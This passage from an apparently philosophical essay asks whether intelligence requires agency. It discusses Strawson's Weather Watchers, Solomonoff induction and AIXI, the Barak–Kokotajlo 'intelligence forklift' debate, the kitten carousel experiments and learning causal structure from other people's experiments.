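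Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, from his book *Mental Reality* (1994), are a more direct challenge, because they have no behaviour to suppress. The Atheist Ethicist blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes his description of them as "a race of sentient, intelligent creatures", rooted to the ground and "profoundly interested in the local weather". They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but no disposition to act on any of them. A later post on the same blog, *Thought experiments on desire* (2018), describes them as plants that want sunshine and light rain and dislike heavy rain and dark clouds. A Weather Watcher who sees a storm coming may hope that it passes to the north, but she has no urge to run or shout and no means of doing either.

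Strawson argues against the theory that wanting something is being disposed to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with Janet, who craves a mango but has none and isn't willing to go shopping. She would try to get one if it were more convenient. A Weather Watcher would not act no matter how convenient it was, so if one really wants the storm to pass, wanting can't be a disposition to act.

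Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks that Strawson succeeds in this, but finds little argument for the close connection Strawson proposes instead, between wanting and experiences of pleasure and displeasure. The philosophers Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who hold that a desire is a disposition to act, resist the Weather Watchers story itself. According to Atheist Ethicist, this counterexample seems to have particularly bothered them.

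Strawson's story is about desire, and he simply stipulates that the creatures are intelligent. Suppose one Weather Watcher has noticed that high, thin clouds from the west bring rain within a day unless the wind turns. She expects rain on the right days, while every storm surprises her neighbour. She seems more intelligent than her neighbour, but Legg and Hutter's equation would give them the same score because neither can do more than one thing. Ned Block's look-up table is the opposite case, since it gives good answers but seems to have no intelligence behind them.

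A critic could object that we understand this story only because it uses words we learned from creatures that act. Children learn "want" from people who reach for things and "expect" from people who pack umbrellas. A rooted creature doesn't act in these ways, so it is less clear that these words mean anything when we apply them to it.

Putnam's paper gives a good answer, although it is about pain. Perhaps nobody would have had the word "pain" if people had never winced or screamed. That would make such behavior necessary for talking about pain as we do, but not for pain to exist. People likewise learned from one another how to talk about expectation, but a creature unlike them might still expect things.

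A more difficult version of the objection concerns what makes a state inside the Weather Watcher an expectation of rain rather than, say, a memory of it. For a person, part of the answer is that the state leads them to pack an umbrella. For the Weather Watcher, the answer has to come from what causes the state and what it leads to in her mind. Dark clouds cause it, it makes her expect wet soil, and she is surprised if the sky clears. That seems enough to distinguish expecting rain from remembering it. It is harder to say what distinguishes hoping for rain from picturing it with pleasure, so the story may be more convincing about belief and reasoning than about desire. Belief and reasoning matter more to the question of intelligence, unless one agrees with Richard Sutton that nothing is intelligent without a goal.

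### Is thinking a kind of action?

Someone who believes that only agents can be intelligent might accept that the Weather Watchers are intelligent but deny that they never act. Suppose one of them decides to work out whether this morning's clouds match those before last year's flood. She seems to be doing something when she goes through the days in order and returns to the question whenever her attention wanders. *Mental Actions*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of an essay collection edited by Lucy O'Brien and Matthew Soteriou, notes that various philosophers have found something active in thinking, judging, choosing, imagining, reasoning and planning, although few have worked out in what sense these are active. Strawson's story leaves room for mental action, because by "action" he means overt, public behaviour, not the kind of action involved in mental arithmetic, as Milligan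 (2007) explains in *Whimsical Desires*.

Philosophers disagree about how much of thinking is action. Strawson argues that most thinking is not, because people do not directly control which thoughts come to them. He holds that a thinker can make an effort to get her mind going, but what then occurs to her is not her doing. This standard seems too strict. Growing beans is something a gardener does, even though she doesn't directly control whether the seeds sprout.

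If thinking is acting, then the Weather Watchers are agents, and they are not a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires agency. But the claim then excludes little, because the silent analyst also counts as an agent, as does any machine that directs its own reasoning, even one sealed in a box. This kind of agency also does not support a definition of intelligence based on success in an environment, since a Weather Watcher's thinking does not change the weather.

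Mental action doesn't cover every case of intelligence either. A Weather Watcher might never direct her thoughts. Correct forecasts would simply occur to her, as the answer to a crossword clue may occur to someone in the bath. If what she had seen before led to correct forecasts in kinds of weather that were new to her, her lack of effort would be a strange reason to deny that she is intelligent. People often admire an insight more when it comes without effort.

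### When someone loses the means to act

Unlike the Weather Watchers, who never had any means of acting, a person can lose hers. Suppose an illness paralyses a mathematician so completely that she can't even blink, but doesn't affect her mind. Hardly anyone would say the illness had made her less intelligent. The natural explanation is that she keeps the ability and has lost only the means of showing it.

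Milligan similarly thinks that being disposed to try is enough for agency. He considers a paralysed person to be an agent still, though an incapacitated one, and thinks paralysis is frustrating partly because the person has dispositions that don't lead to actions. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* likewise holds that the body's inability to carry out what the brain intends doesn't reduce the brain's capacity for agency. The paper compares this to poker, where the player who makes the best decisions may still lose because of bad cards.

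Kasirzadeh and McGeer caution that living creatures' abilities fade with disuse, as a neglected second language does, whereas a vase stays fragile without ever being struck. These abilities depend on practice, which in turn depends on feedback. A paralysed pianist would presumably lose her skill, but a paralysed mathematician could keep constructing proofs in her head and discover mistakes by running into contradictions. Even the pianist would still have her skill on the first day of her paralysis, since disuse affects only how long she keeps it. Kasirzadeh and McGeer also grant that an exact physical copy of a skilled creature would have the same skills, despite never having practised.

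Doctors see patients in a condition something like the mathematician's. Some people with severe brain injuries make no response at the bedside when asked to move a hand, yet follow instructions in a brain scanner. The examiner may ask a patient to imagine playing tennis, then to rest, then to imagine it again. If the patient is following the instructions, brain activity starts and stops with them, in regions that are active when healthy volunteers do the same task. A brief burst of activity might be an automatic reaction to the word "tennis", but activity that continues until the examiner says to rest, and returns on request, is much harder to explain unless the patient understands the instructions and is cooperating.

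This method has the same logic as Putnam's decoded brain waves. Researchers learn what the activity means from people who can report what they are imagining, then look for it in people who can't. A patient who shows no such activity may be asleep or unable to hear, or may be conscious but find the task too difficult, so a negative result proves little. A positive result is good evidence that a patient can understand and follow a simple instruction, but imagining tennis when asked is much simpler than doing mathematics.

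These patients also have some connection to action. They acted for years before their injuries, and the scanner gives them a new way to act, because imagining tennis on request now has an effect outside their heads. If an examiner and a patient agree that imagining tennis means "yes" and imagining some other activity means "no", the patient can answer questions, and each answer can change what the examiner asks next. This makes her an agent even in the plain sense that she and her surroundings affect each other. But she presumably understood speech just as well the day before the scan. The scan gave her a way to answer, and it would be very odd to say that it also made her intelligent.

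### A mind with no way out

A scanner can restore a patient's channel for action, but the Weather Watchers never had one. They could perhaps act if someone gave them limbs and an urge to use them, but this doesn't show that they are disposed to act, because one can always invent such conditions. Milligan points out that if anything may count as a condition, he already has a disposition to create universes, since he would create them if he became a deity with the power and purpose to do so.

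Strawson therefore proposes, and Milligan accepts, that the conditions that bring out a thing's disposition cannot include turning the thing into an agent. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan and Isolde*. A heap of the chemicals that make up his body has no such disposition, even though it would applaud if someone first arranged it into Milligan. By this rule, the Weather Watchers have no hidden disposition to act, at least outwardly, so anyone who thinks they are intelligent must find their intelligence in something else.

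Strawson faces a similar problem about experience in *‘Mental’*, another chapter of the same book. He defines a mental being as one capable of experience, so that people still qualify during dreamless sleep. He sees that this raises the question "Capable given what?" and answers that the being must already have all the equipment that experience requires, whatever that turns out to be.

The same idea works for intelligence. To decide whether a mind had an ability before someone gave it an output, we can ask how much of that ability the new part supplies. Suppose engineers run a cable from a Weather Watcher to a lamp that lights up when she expects rain. If the lamp predicts rain reliably and the cable only carries a signal, she was already forecasting before the engineers arrived. But if the lamp is reliable only because they put their own weather model in its base, the model is doing the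 forecasting. The heap of chemicals fails this test because whoever arranged it into a man would be supplying everything that gives the man his abilities. For the same reason, Putnam has to specify that scientists decode the brain waves by a *relatively simple* scheme. With an elaborate enough scheme, someone could decode the flickering of a candle into a proof of Pythagoras' theorem, but the proof would come from the scheme.

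This also suggests that a chess analyst who has no output at all is as strong a player as she would be with a cable connecting her to a board. The cable would carry her moves without helping to choose them, so it is more like the battery that a robot lacks than like a new part of her mind. A behaviourist could object that the cable is one more invented condition. But nobody has to connect it, or even be able to, because imagining it is only a way of asking what already goes on inside her without it.

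A system isn't intelligent just because something inside it varies with the problem in front of it. The mercury in a sealed barometer varies with the weather, and a cable and lamp could make that visible too. A correct output doesn't prove much either. Strawson describes a machine that sorts circles from squares simply because it has a round hole and a square hole, and each shape falls through only one. To count as intelligent, a Weather Watcher has to do things the barometer and the sorting machine cannot, such as learning from a wrong forecast or working out what an unfamiliar cloud might bring. We would require the same of a forecaster who could walk and talk.

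## Is a system that only predicts intelligent?

A Weather Watcher can't act on her forecasts, but she can still get better at making them. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out how a forecaster would predict if it made the best possible use of its evidence. Marcus Hutter later added the parts that distinguish an agent from a predictor, turning Solomonoff's predictor into AIXI, the agent at the top of the universal intelligence scale.

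### Solomonoff's predictor

Suppose a source sends out a string of 0s and 1s, and a predictor has to give the probability that the next symbol will be a 1. As Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Solomonoff imagined someone writing a computer program at random by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Any particular 10-bit program then has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Some of these random programs would print a string that begins with x, the symbols seen so far. Adding up their probabilities gives

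$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p \text{ prints } x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program p in bits. The predictor's probability for a 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$, the share of this total that belongs to programs whose next symbol is a 1.

Suppose the source has sent 01010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program alternates forever, so its next symbol is 0. A 20-bit program alternates for eight symbols and then prints only 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If a 1 arrives anyway, the predictor drops the shorter program and relies entirely on the longer one. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any string and no computer can calculate the whole sum, so this predictor is an ideal that nobody could run.

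Many sources are partly random. The best possible forecast for a biased coin, for example, is its true probability of landing heads. Let $\mu_t$ be the true probability that symbol t is a 0, and $\xi_t$ the predictor's probability for the same thing. Solomonoff proved that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\left[(\xi_t - \mu_t)^2\right] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + c$$

where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the source, and c is a constant that does not depend on the source. For a source of 100 bits' complexity, the first term is 0.5 × 0.693 × 100, or about 35. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound twice as large, about 69, because it counts the error on the probability of a 1 as well as the equal error on the probability of a 0.

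The left-hand side adds up errors over an infinite future, so if the total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero. A forecast that is wrong by 40 percentage points adds 0.16 to the total. Leaving the constant aside, a total of 35 allows roughly 220 errors of that size, or 350,000 errors of one percentage point. The bound does not limit how late the large errors can occur.

This guarantee also covers some decisions. Someone might use the forecasts to decide each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and lose something each time she decides wrongly. Hutter shows that her average loss approaches that of someone who knows the true probabilities. Her actions matter to her, but they don't change the weather. Hutter calls an environment passive if the agent's outputs do not influence it. The Two Coins Game is passive too, because a guess affects the player's winnings but not the coins. Hutter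 thinks it fair to say that sequence prediction "has been solved in a universal way", apart from the impossible amount of computing involved.

### What AIXI adds

What an agent sees next may depend on what it does, so Hutter replaces programs that only print symbols with programs that take the agent's actions as input and print what the agent perceives in response. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with its history and gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff's predictor does.

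The next addition is reward. AIXI prefers futures that bring it more reward, whereas Solomonoff's predictor has no preference about whether the next bit is a 0 or a 1.

Finally, AIXI plans. It chooses its action at step k by

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m)\; \xi(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

Here a stands for actions, e for perceptions and r for the reward included in each perception, and m is the last step AIXI considers. The term $\xi(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$ is the total weight of the programs that would output those perceptions in response to those actions. For each action it could take next, AIXI averages the total reward over all possible futures, weighted by their probability, assuming that it will make the best available choice at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest average.

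Legg and Hutter's playground example shows why accurate prediction is not enough for planning. An agent at the bottom of a slide can rest for a small reward or climb the ladder for none. From the top it slides down, which gives sixteen times the reward that resting would have given at that step. An agent that looks only one step ahead will stay at the bottom, even if it knows exactly what each action leads to.

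Unlike prediction, planning requires choosing how far ahead to look. Hutter regards this choice as the only significant arbitrary element in AIXI. One option he considers is an agent that looks about as far ahead as it has already lived, since people aged k seldom plan more than another k years ahead.

Legg and Hutter describe how the two ideals are related and identify a test that corresponds to each. The C-Test consists of letter-sequence puzzles graded by complexity.

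| | If the environment ignores what the system does | If the environment responds |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal system | Solomonoff induction | AIXI |
| Matching test | C-Test | Universal intelligence |

Legg and Hutter call both ideals universal agents, although the outputs of Solomonoff's predictor don't affect what happens next. They seem to regard prediction as agency in an environment that doesn't respond.

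### Two doors

Hutter shows that Solomonoff's guarantee has no equivalent for agents. No agent, including AIXI, can be guaranteed a total shortfall in reward that depends only on the complexity of its environment.

His example amounts to a choice between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step for the rest of the agent's life, and the other leads to 0 at every step, with no way back. There are two possible worlds, identical except that the doors are swapped, and the agent can't tell which one it is in before it chooses. Over 100 steps, an agent that knows which world it is in collects 100. An agent that doesn't know and always picks the left door collects 100 in one world and nothing in the other. Tossing a coin gives it an expected reward of 50 in each world, and no policy can guarantee more than that in both. Over a million steps the shortfall grows to 500,000, even though both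 worlds still have very short descriptions.

A predictor that watches somebody else walk through a door may be wrong about the first reward, but after seeing it, the predictor can forecast all the others. An agent that has walked through the wrong door learns just as quickly to predict an endless run of zeros with perfect accuracy, but it cannot change them.

In Hutter's other example, no mistake is fatal. A lock accepts one code out of about a million, and a wrong try reveals only that the code was wrong. Whatever order an agent tries the codes in, there is some code it would reach only after nearly a million attempts, even though about 20 bits are enough to describe it. A predictor watching someone use the lock sees the correct code the first time. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the result of the action it took.

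The same difference can make AIXI's mistakes permanent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examine what happens when someone changes the programming language that determines how long each description is. The change adds at most a constant number of errors when a system predicts a computable sequence, but it can be disastrous for AIXI. For any computable policy, such as never doing anything, they construct a language that gives great weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. If the policy is to do nothing, AIXI does nothing unless the future reward it expects from that is already close to zero. Because it never tries anything else, it never sees evidence that other actions wouldn't end its reward.

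AIXI gets the highest possible score only if the test weights environments the same way AIXI does. Leike and Hutter show that with different weights, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI that does nothing because it expects acting to have bad results is also an example of idle intelligence, since its inaction comes from the same calculation that is supposed to make it the most intelligent agent.

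More exploration would correct the unfounded fear, but exploration is dangerous when some fears are justified. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows, roughly, that if destruction is repeatedly possible, an agent that explores enough to become near-optimal in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers a trap much like the two doors and lets the agent hand a decision to an adviser. An adviser who knows which door is which can supply information that the agent couldn't safely get for itself.

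None of this makes prediction a lesser form of intelligence. The agent chose the wrong door because it had no information to go on, not because it was stupid, and Hutter himself suggests counting the choice as one wrong decision instead of holding all the lost reward against the agent. Without that guarantee, success in an environment that responds to the agent depends on luck or outside help as well as intelligence, which is less true of success at forecasting.

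Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't fully apply to real predictors, though. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose logarithmic score is, on average, at most η bits worse than the ideal's. Its total error in a given environment is still finite, but the bound includes an extra term proportional to $\eta \cdot 2^{K}$, where K is the environment's complexity. When K is 100 bits, $2^{K}$ is more than $10^{30}$.

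Li and Teng also show that errors of this order can occur. Suppose the ideal predictor gives some opening string a probability of one in a million. An imitation could copy the ideal everywhere except after that opening, where it predicts 50–50 odds for each of the next million symbols. This adds at most one bit to its average loss, because the opening is so rare. But if the actual source always begins that way, the imitation makes a million useless forecasts in a row. Averaged over environments in proportion to their weights, the extra error is only of order η. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models can score well on benchmarks and still fail badly in unusual situations.

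### Intelligence as a forklift

Language models are the closest thing we have to a general predictor. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, the model learns from an enormous variety of sources to assign probabilities to the next fragment of text. In 2023, the computer scientist Boaz Barak cited pretraining to argue that intelligence and agency can be separated.

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, Barak compares intelligence with physical strength. He is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry 300 kg, but he and a forklift together are stronger than she is. If strength means what one can do with it, he says, it makes sense to treat it as a property of a system and not of an individual. A pretrained language model would then be an intelligence forklift, which adds intelligence to whatever agent uses it but has no aims of its own. Many problems can be posed as continuing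 a text. For example, someone could give a model all of last year's physics papers and ask it for the next one.

The forklift analogy shows that the intelligence and the goal can belong to different things, but not that one can understand intelligence without mentioning goals. Barak measures strength by what people can do with it, so a forklift counts as strong because of the loads it would lift with a driver in the seat. Legg and Hutter could likewise measure a predictor's intelligence by what it contributes to some agent's success.

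Eric Drexler has long argued against picturing advanced AI as a single powerful agent. In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, he describes intelligence as a resource for solving problems, not an entity. He also separates two abilities that the word covers. People call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and adults because of what they can do. An adult with severe amnesia may have great expertise but learn nothing new. Developers can separate the two abilities in machines by training a system, testing it, and then running millions of copies that no longer change. Drexler sees the result as a pool of resources that people can combine as they like, not a single being that wants something.

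His examples include vision models working with vehicle controllers, and a system that steers a car acts on its surroundings and responds to them. So his argument is mainly against the idea that intelligence requires a unified being with a will of its own. It leaves open whether a system with no connection to action could be intelligent.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Barak in the discussion of *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*. He agrees that intelligence and agency are different, and that a system could in principle have a lot of one and little of the other. But he says that in practice, the main ways of producing one also produce the other. A neural network trained to accomplish many difficult tasks becomes highly agentic and also develops a good model of the world. He concedes that training a network to predict text mostly gives it intelligence rather than agency, but says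 that unlimited training would give it agency too, especially if the text included records of what its earlier versions did. Well before that point, competition gives people a reason to turn the predictor into an agent. They can do this easily, as they did with AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model pursue a goal over many steps.

This is a good argument about what people are likely to build, but making it means granting most of what Barak needs on the conceptual question. Barak replied that he had never denied people could build useful agents from predictors, and Kokotajlo said that in that case Barak was "preaching to the choir".

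They still disagreed about how much one can conclude from the predictor's share of the computing power. Barak estimated that the pretrained model accounted for 99.9% of the computing power in systems like GPT-3.5. Since he thinks intelligence grows with computing power, he attributed nearly all of the intelligence to that model. He argued that nobody could give a model trillions of training steps by having it act and then wait for a reward.

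That estimate is now out of date. Developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming and receives a reward when it succeeds. Few publish how they divide their computing power, but when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. That would put pretraining's share nearer half than 99.9%. But shares of computing power are a crude guide to where an ability comes from. Reinforcement learning on hard problems works largely because the pretrained model already gets some of them right. A model that never succeeded would have no rewards to learn from.

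As with the Weather Watcher's cable and lamp, the question is how much of the ability the new part supplies. A short program that feeds a model's answers back to it and runs the commands it writes supplies very little, so a predictor that can do difficult work with that program already had most of the ability. Extensive reinforcement learning adds much more. If a model solves a problem only after such training, it is less clear that the original predictor had the ability and just lacked a way to use it.

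### Prediction and steering

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat intelligence as two kinds of work, prediction and steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn another kind of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise count anything that does the work of intelligence as intelligent. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate.

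Yudkowsky and Soares say that prediction has a single standard. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue, and her score is the probability she gave to whatever turned out to be true. If she says 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (They give 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) If she says 100%, it is 0.8, so this rule rewards her for exaggerating.

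Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the temptation to exaggerate. An honest 80% has an expected score of about −0.50, whereas claiming 99% has an expected score of about −0.93, because each of the rare misses lowers the score so much. Claiming 100% and being wrong even once gives a score of minus infinity. Other rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithm gives the same total whether one asks about the sky's colour and the wetness of the ground together or one after the other.

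Good predictors with the same information tend to agree, because they are judged by the same standard against the same reality. Solomonoff's bound makes this precise in the ideal case, since any two predictors that approach the true probabilities must also approach each other.

Steering has no such standard, because someone has to choose the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Accuracy converges; steering does not." If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza is a failure for her and a success for him. Two equally brilliant generals may fight on opposite sides of a war.

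The division is visible in AIXI's formula, where choosing a programming language fixes the weights $\xi$ but the rewards r could be anything. If we replace every reward r with 1 − r, AIXI will make the same forecasts from the same history but choose the actions it would otherwise most avoid. This reversed AIXI forecasts and plans exactly as well as the original, but Legg and Hutter's measure would put it near the bottom because the measure would still count the original rewards.

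In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (2025), the philosophers Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens argue that prediction and action are harder to separate in living things. They use a theory in which the brain constantly works to reduce the gap between its predictions and its sensory input. An animal can close that gap by changing its predictions or by acting to make them come true. On this view, accurate prediction is central to biological intelligence, but its purpose is control, which keeps the animal alive.

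This is a plausible account of why animals predict, and a reason to doubt that evolution would ever produce a pure predictor. But what an ability is for is different from what it consists of. Someone could say that eyesight evolved to guide movement without concluding that a paralysed person with perfect vision can't really see. Poth and colleagues also think language models are worse than animals at fitting abstract knowledge to a particular new situation. That is a criticism of how well these systems predict, and a better predictor could in principle overcome this weakness.

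### Half an intelligence?

A pure predictor has no goal, but that alone doesn't make it less intelligent. As the reversed AIXI shows, a goal isn't a part of intelligence that a system can have more or less of. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point when they say that one can teach someone to drive without knowing where she wants to go. If intelligence consists of prediction and steering, whether a pure predictor has only half of it depends on whether it also lacks the skill of steering.

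In some cases, choosing what to do clearly takes intelligence that prediction doesn't. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict with certainty the board position after any series of moves, but most of them play badly. Finding a good move among billions of possible continuations takes a great deal of intelligent work, and a system that forecasts the weather doesn't have to do that kind of work.

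Some predictors can hardly avoid planning. To forecast a grandmaster's next move in an unfamiliar position, a system has to find the move she would find, which takes her planning or something equivalent. So a predictor's skill at steering depends a lot on what it predicts. A predictor of human writing has to handle proofs, plans and arguments, and it will need much more of that skill than a barometer does. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that excellent prediction of any kind requires steering, because the predictor must choose what to investigate and what to think about.

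A predictor that only watches may also be wrong about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Solomonoff's bound covers only its predictions of what the source actually sends. A system that has seen only masters' games may predict those games very well but be quite wrong about what would follow a move no master plays, so it could give poor advice. Acting doesn't automatically solve this problem, because AIXI also generally learns to predict the results only of the actions it takes. But an agent can at least try the unusual move and observe what follows.

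I would not call a pure predictor half an intelligence, because that suggests it lacks something in every setting. Hutter notes that AIXI reduces to Solomonoff's predictor if it considers only passive environments. In a world that never responds, planning doesn't help, and the best predictor is as intelligent as anything could be. Legg and Hutter's broader measure would give a pure predictor only partial credit, because most of its test environments do respond.

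The silent chess analyst works out which move is best, so she does everything AIXI does except send the output. The pure predictor never moves a piece either, but it works out which move the player will make. If the player is tired and about to blunder, the predictor should put most of its probability on the blunder, even though another move is better.

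## Does a mind have to act in order to learn?

The developmental claim that nothing becomes intelligent without acting could mean that the learner itself has to act, or only that someone does. For example, a predictor that watches chess games can learn from moves it never made, but other players had to make those moves and respond to them. The evidence comes from statistics, machine learning and studies of kittens, and much of it doesn't settle whether the learner could have learned by watching someone else act.

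### The kitten carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for some hours each day that the kittens spent in pairs in a lighted carousel. One kitten in each pair walked freely and pulled along the other, which could not walk, so both saw much the same scene. Held and Hein then tested them on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reports that the kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, while those that had ridden gave no sign of it. Held and Hein concluded that visual skills of this kind develop only if the animal moves itself.

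In a follow-up study that seemed to strengthen the case, each kitten saw through one eye while it walked and through the other while it rode. It later passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed them with the other. This makes it unlikely that riding had simply left the animals too timid to respond to what they saw.

But other researchers had trouble repeating the original result, and one team suspected that the carried kittens had paid less attention. The team let some kittens watch toy cars race round a track and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. None of these kittens walked, but they could judge depth on the cliff, whereas kittens that got the same amount of light and nothing to interest them could not. The study with one eye at a time doesn't rule out this explanation, because a kitten may have been bored whenever it rode.

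Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, describe two more problems. First, all the kittens, even the carried ones, could move their heads and eyes, so nobody has shown that a completely motionless kitten would learn. Second, the carried kittens may have seen the drop but not yet learned to connect what they saw with what their legs should do. The cliff tests where an animal puts its feet, which is only indirect evidence of what it sees. If the kittens did see the drop, the experiment is about learning to guide one's own legs by sight. It would be unsurprising if that took practice with legs, and it would tell us little about a Weather Watcher, who has no legs.

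A more recent study put pairs of mice on trackballs in front of screens. One mouse's running controlled both displays, and only that mouse's visual processing developed normally. Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that the other mouse lacked control and also saw changes that didn't match its own steps, and either could explain the result.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to separate control of a movement from the sensations it produces, using 35 pairs of blindfolded people. The members of each pair held devices that were attached to the same bar and vibrated according to the distance of objects above them. One person moved the bar and the other let it carry their hand along, so both felt nearly the same thing. They then had to say which of two objects was wider, when one was 5 cm wide and the other 8 cm. The researchers found no evidence that controlling the movement made people more accurate.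 This is weak evidence that control doesn't matter, since several participants said they had used strategies that did not rely on perceiving space. The study also tested adults using a skill they mostly had already, not infants acquiring one.

Held's team had found that adults wearing prisms that shifted everything sideways learned to correct for the shift when they moved their own hand, but not when an experimenter moved it for them. Some later studies found no significant difference between the two conditions, and a few found that people could adapt without moving at all. According to Bermejo and colleagues, researchers at the time came to agree that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

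Enactivists, who see perception as a skilled activity of a body in its surroundings, still hold that activity is necessary for learning to perceive, or is even part of that learning. Bermejo and colleagues defend this view, but they count paying attention as activity. They say activity can be almost entirely invisible, as when a patient with locked-in syndrome learns to operate a computer through brain signals. The kittens watching toy cars were also active by this standard. This makes the claim compatible with the toy-car experiment but also much weaker, since the silent chess analyst, who pays close attention to every game, would count as active too.

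### Two switches

A better argument for acting comes from statistics. Suppose a learner watches two switches that are each on half the time and agree 90% of the time. Both are on 45% of the time, both are off 45% of the time, and each possible mismatch occurs 5% of the time. The first switch might drive the second, the second might drive the first, or a hidden timer might drive both, with each switch copying it about 95% of the time.

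All three arrangements look the same from outside. The learner could watch for a thousand years and forecast the switches as well as possible without finding out which arrangement it was watching. The arrangements behave differently only when someone intervenes and sets a switch.

| | First drives second | Second drives first | Hidden timer drives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the first on: chance that the second is on | 90% | 90% | 90% |
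| Someone sets the first to on: chance that the second is on | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Someone sets the second to on: chance that the first is on | 50% | 90% | 50% |

A single try is only weak evidence, because the second switch may happen to be on anyway. If someone sets the first switch to on ten times and the second is on in nine of them, it is about 40 times as likely that the first drives the second as that either one of the other two arrangements holds, assuming all three were equally likely to begin with.

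A mind can sometimes learn what causes what just by watching. For example, whether it rains might have no connection to whether a lawn sprinkler is on, while wet grass is correlated with both. The wet grass then isn't causing either of them, because if it were, the rain and the sprinkler would be correlated too. But observations generally don't settle what causes what, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

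This argument shows that something has to interfere with the switches, but it doesn't have to be the learner. A bystander can learn the answer by watching another person's tries, and a lightning strike that trips the first switch would work as well as a person flipping it. The learner does need to know that the second switch didn't influence whether the first was flipped. Suppose a caretaker turns the first switch on whenever she notices that the second is on. A bystander who thinks she is choosing at random will wrongly conclude that the first controls the second. An experimenter who decides each try by tossing a coin knows that the second switch isn't influencing the choice. This is an advantage of doing one's own experiments, though the experimenter can also tell the bystander about the coin.

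### Learning from other people's experiments

Someone who reads a scientific paper hasn't done the experiment, but the data in the paper are still experimental data. Lampinen and colleagues build on this to ask whether a system could learn from a textbook of past experiments how to do successful new ones.

Their first test used a small artificial world with five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The pattern of influence changed from one episode to the next. In every episode, an expert program set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the rest. It then had to make one particular variable as large as possible, and used what it had found to choose the best action. A neural network learned only to imitate records of the expert. It took no actions of its own in training, and D never influenced E in the records, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network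 act for itself in worlds where E depended mainly on D.

The network came close to the best possible reward. Simpler methods can also do fairly well at this task, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the network's choices with those of four such methods, including repeating the earlier action that had given the highest value and relying only on correlations. The network matched the expert significantly better than any of them. In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in any episode, and a cue marked which ones. The network learned to test only those five, once each, even when it had never seen the expert test that combination.

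The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object brought a reward. Its instructions included four worked examples, in which only two of these features determined the reward. It could still solve puzzles where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

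Explanations also helped in a way that bears on the two switches. In one set of records, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the records did not show which feature mattered. Some networks also learned to predict explanations that mentioned only the shape. When the researchers later separated the features, those networks chose by shape. They could learn this without experimenting because the explanations came from someone who already knew the answer.

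So a learner can acquire a general method for discovering causes without acting, provided that someone else has experimented and left a record. But Lampinen and colleagues found that to discover the causes in a new world, the network had to set the variables and not merely observe them. Presumably it could also have discovered the causes by watching someone else set the variables, since the expert tested every variable in a fixed order that required no special judgment.

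These were small, simple worlds with no feedback loops and an almost unlimited supply of records from a near-perfect expert. Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that learning from records is as good as learning by doing. Learning by doing is often much more efficient for people, animals and machines, partly because an expert's records contain few mistakes to learn from. A student driver who has only watched someone stay in lane won't have seen how to recover after drifting out of it.

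### What a capable agent has to know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that is good enough at reaching a wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

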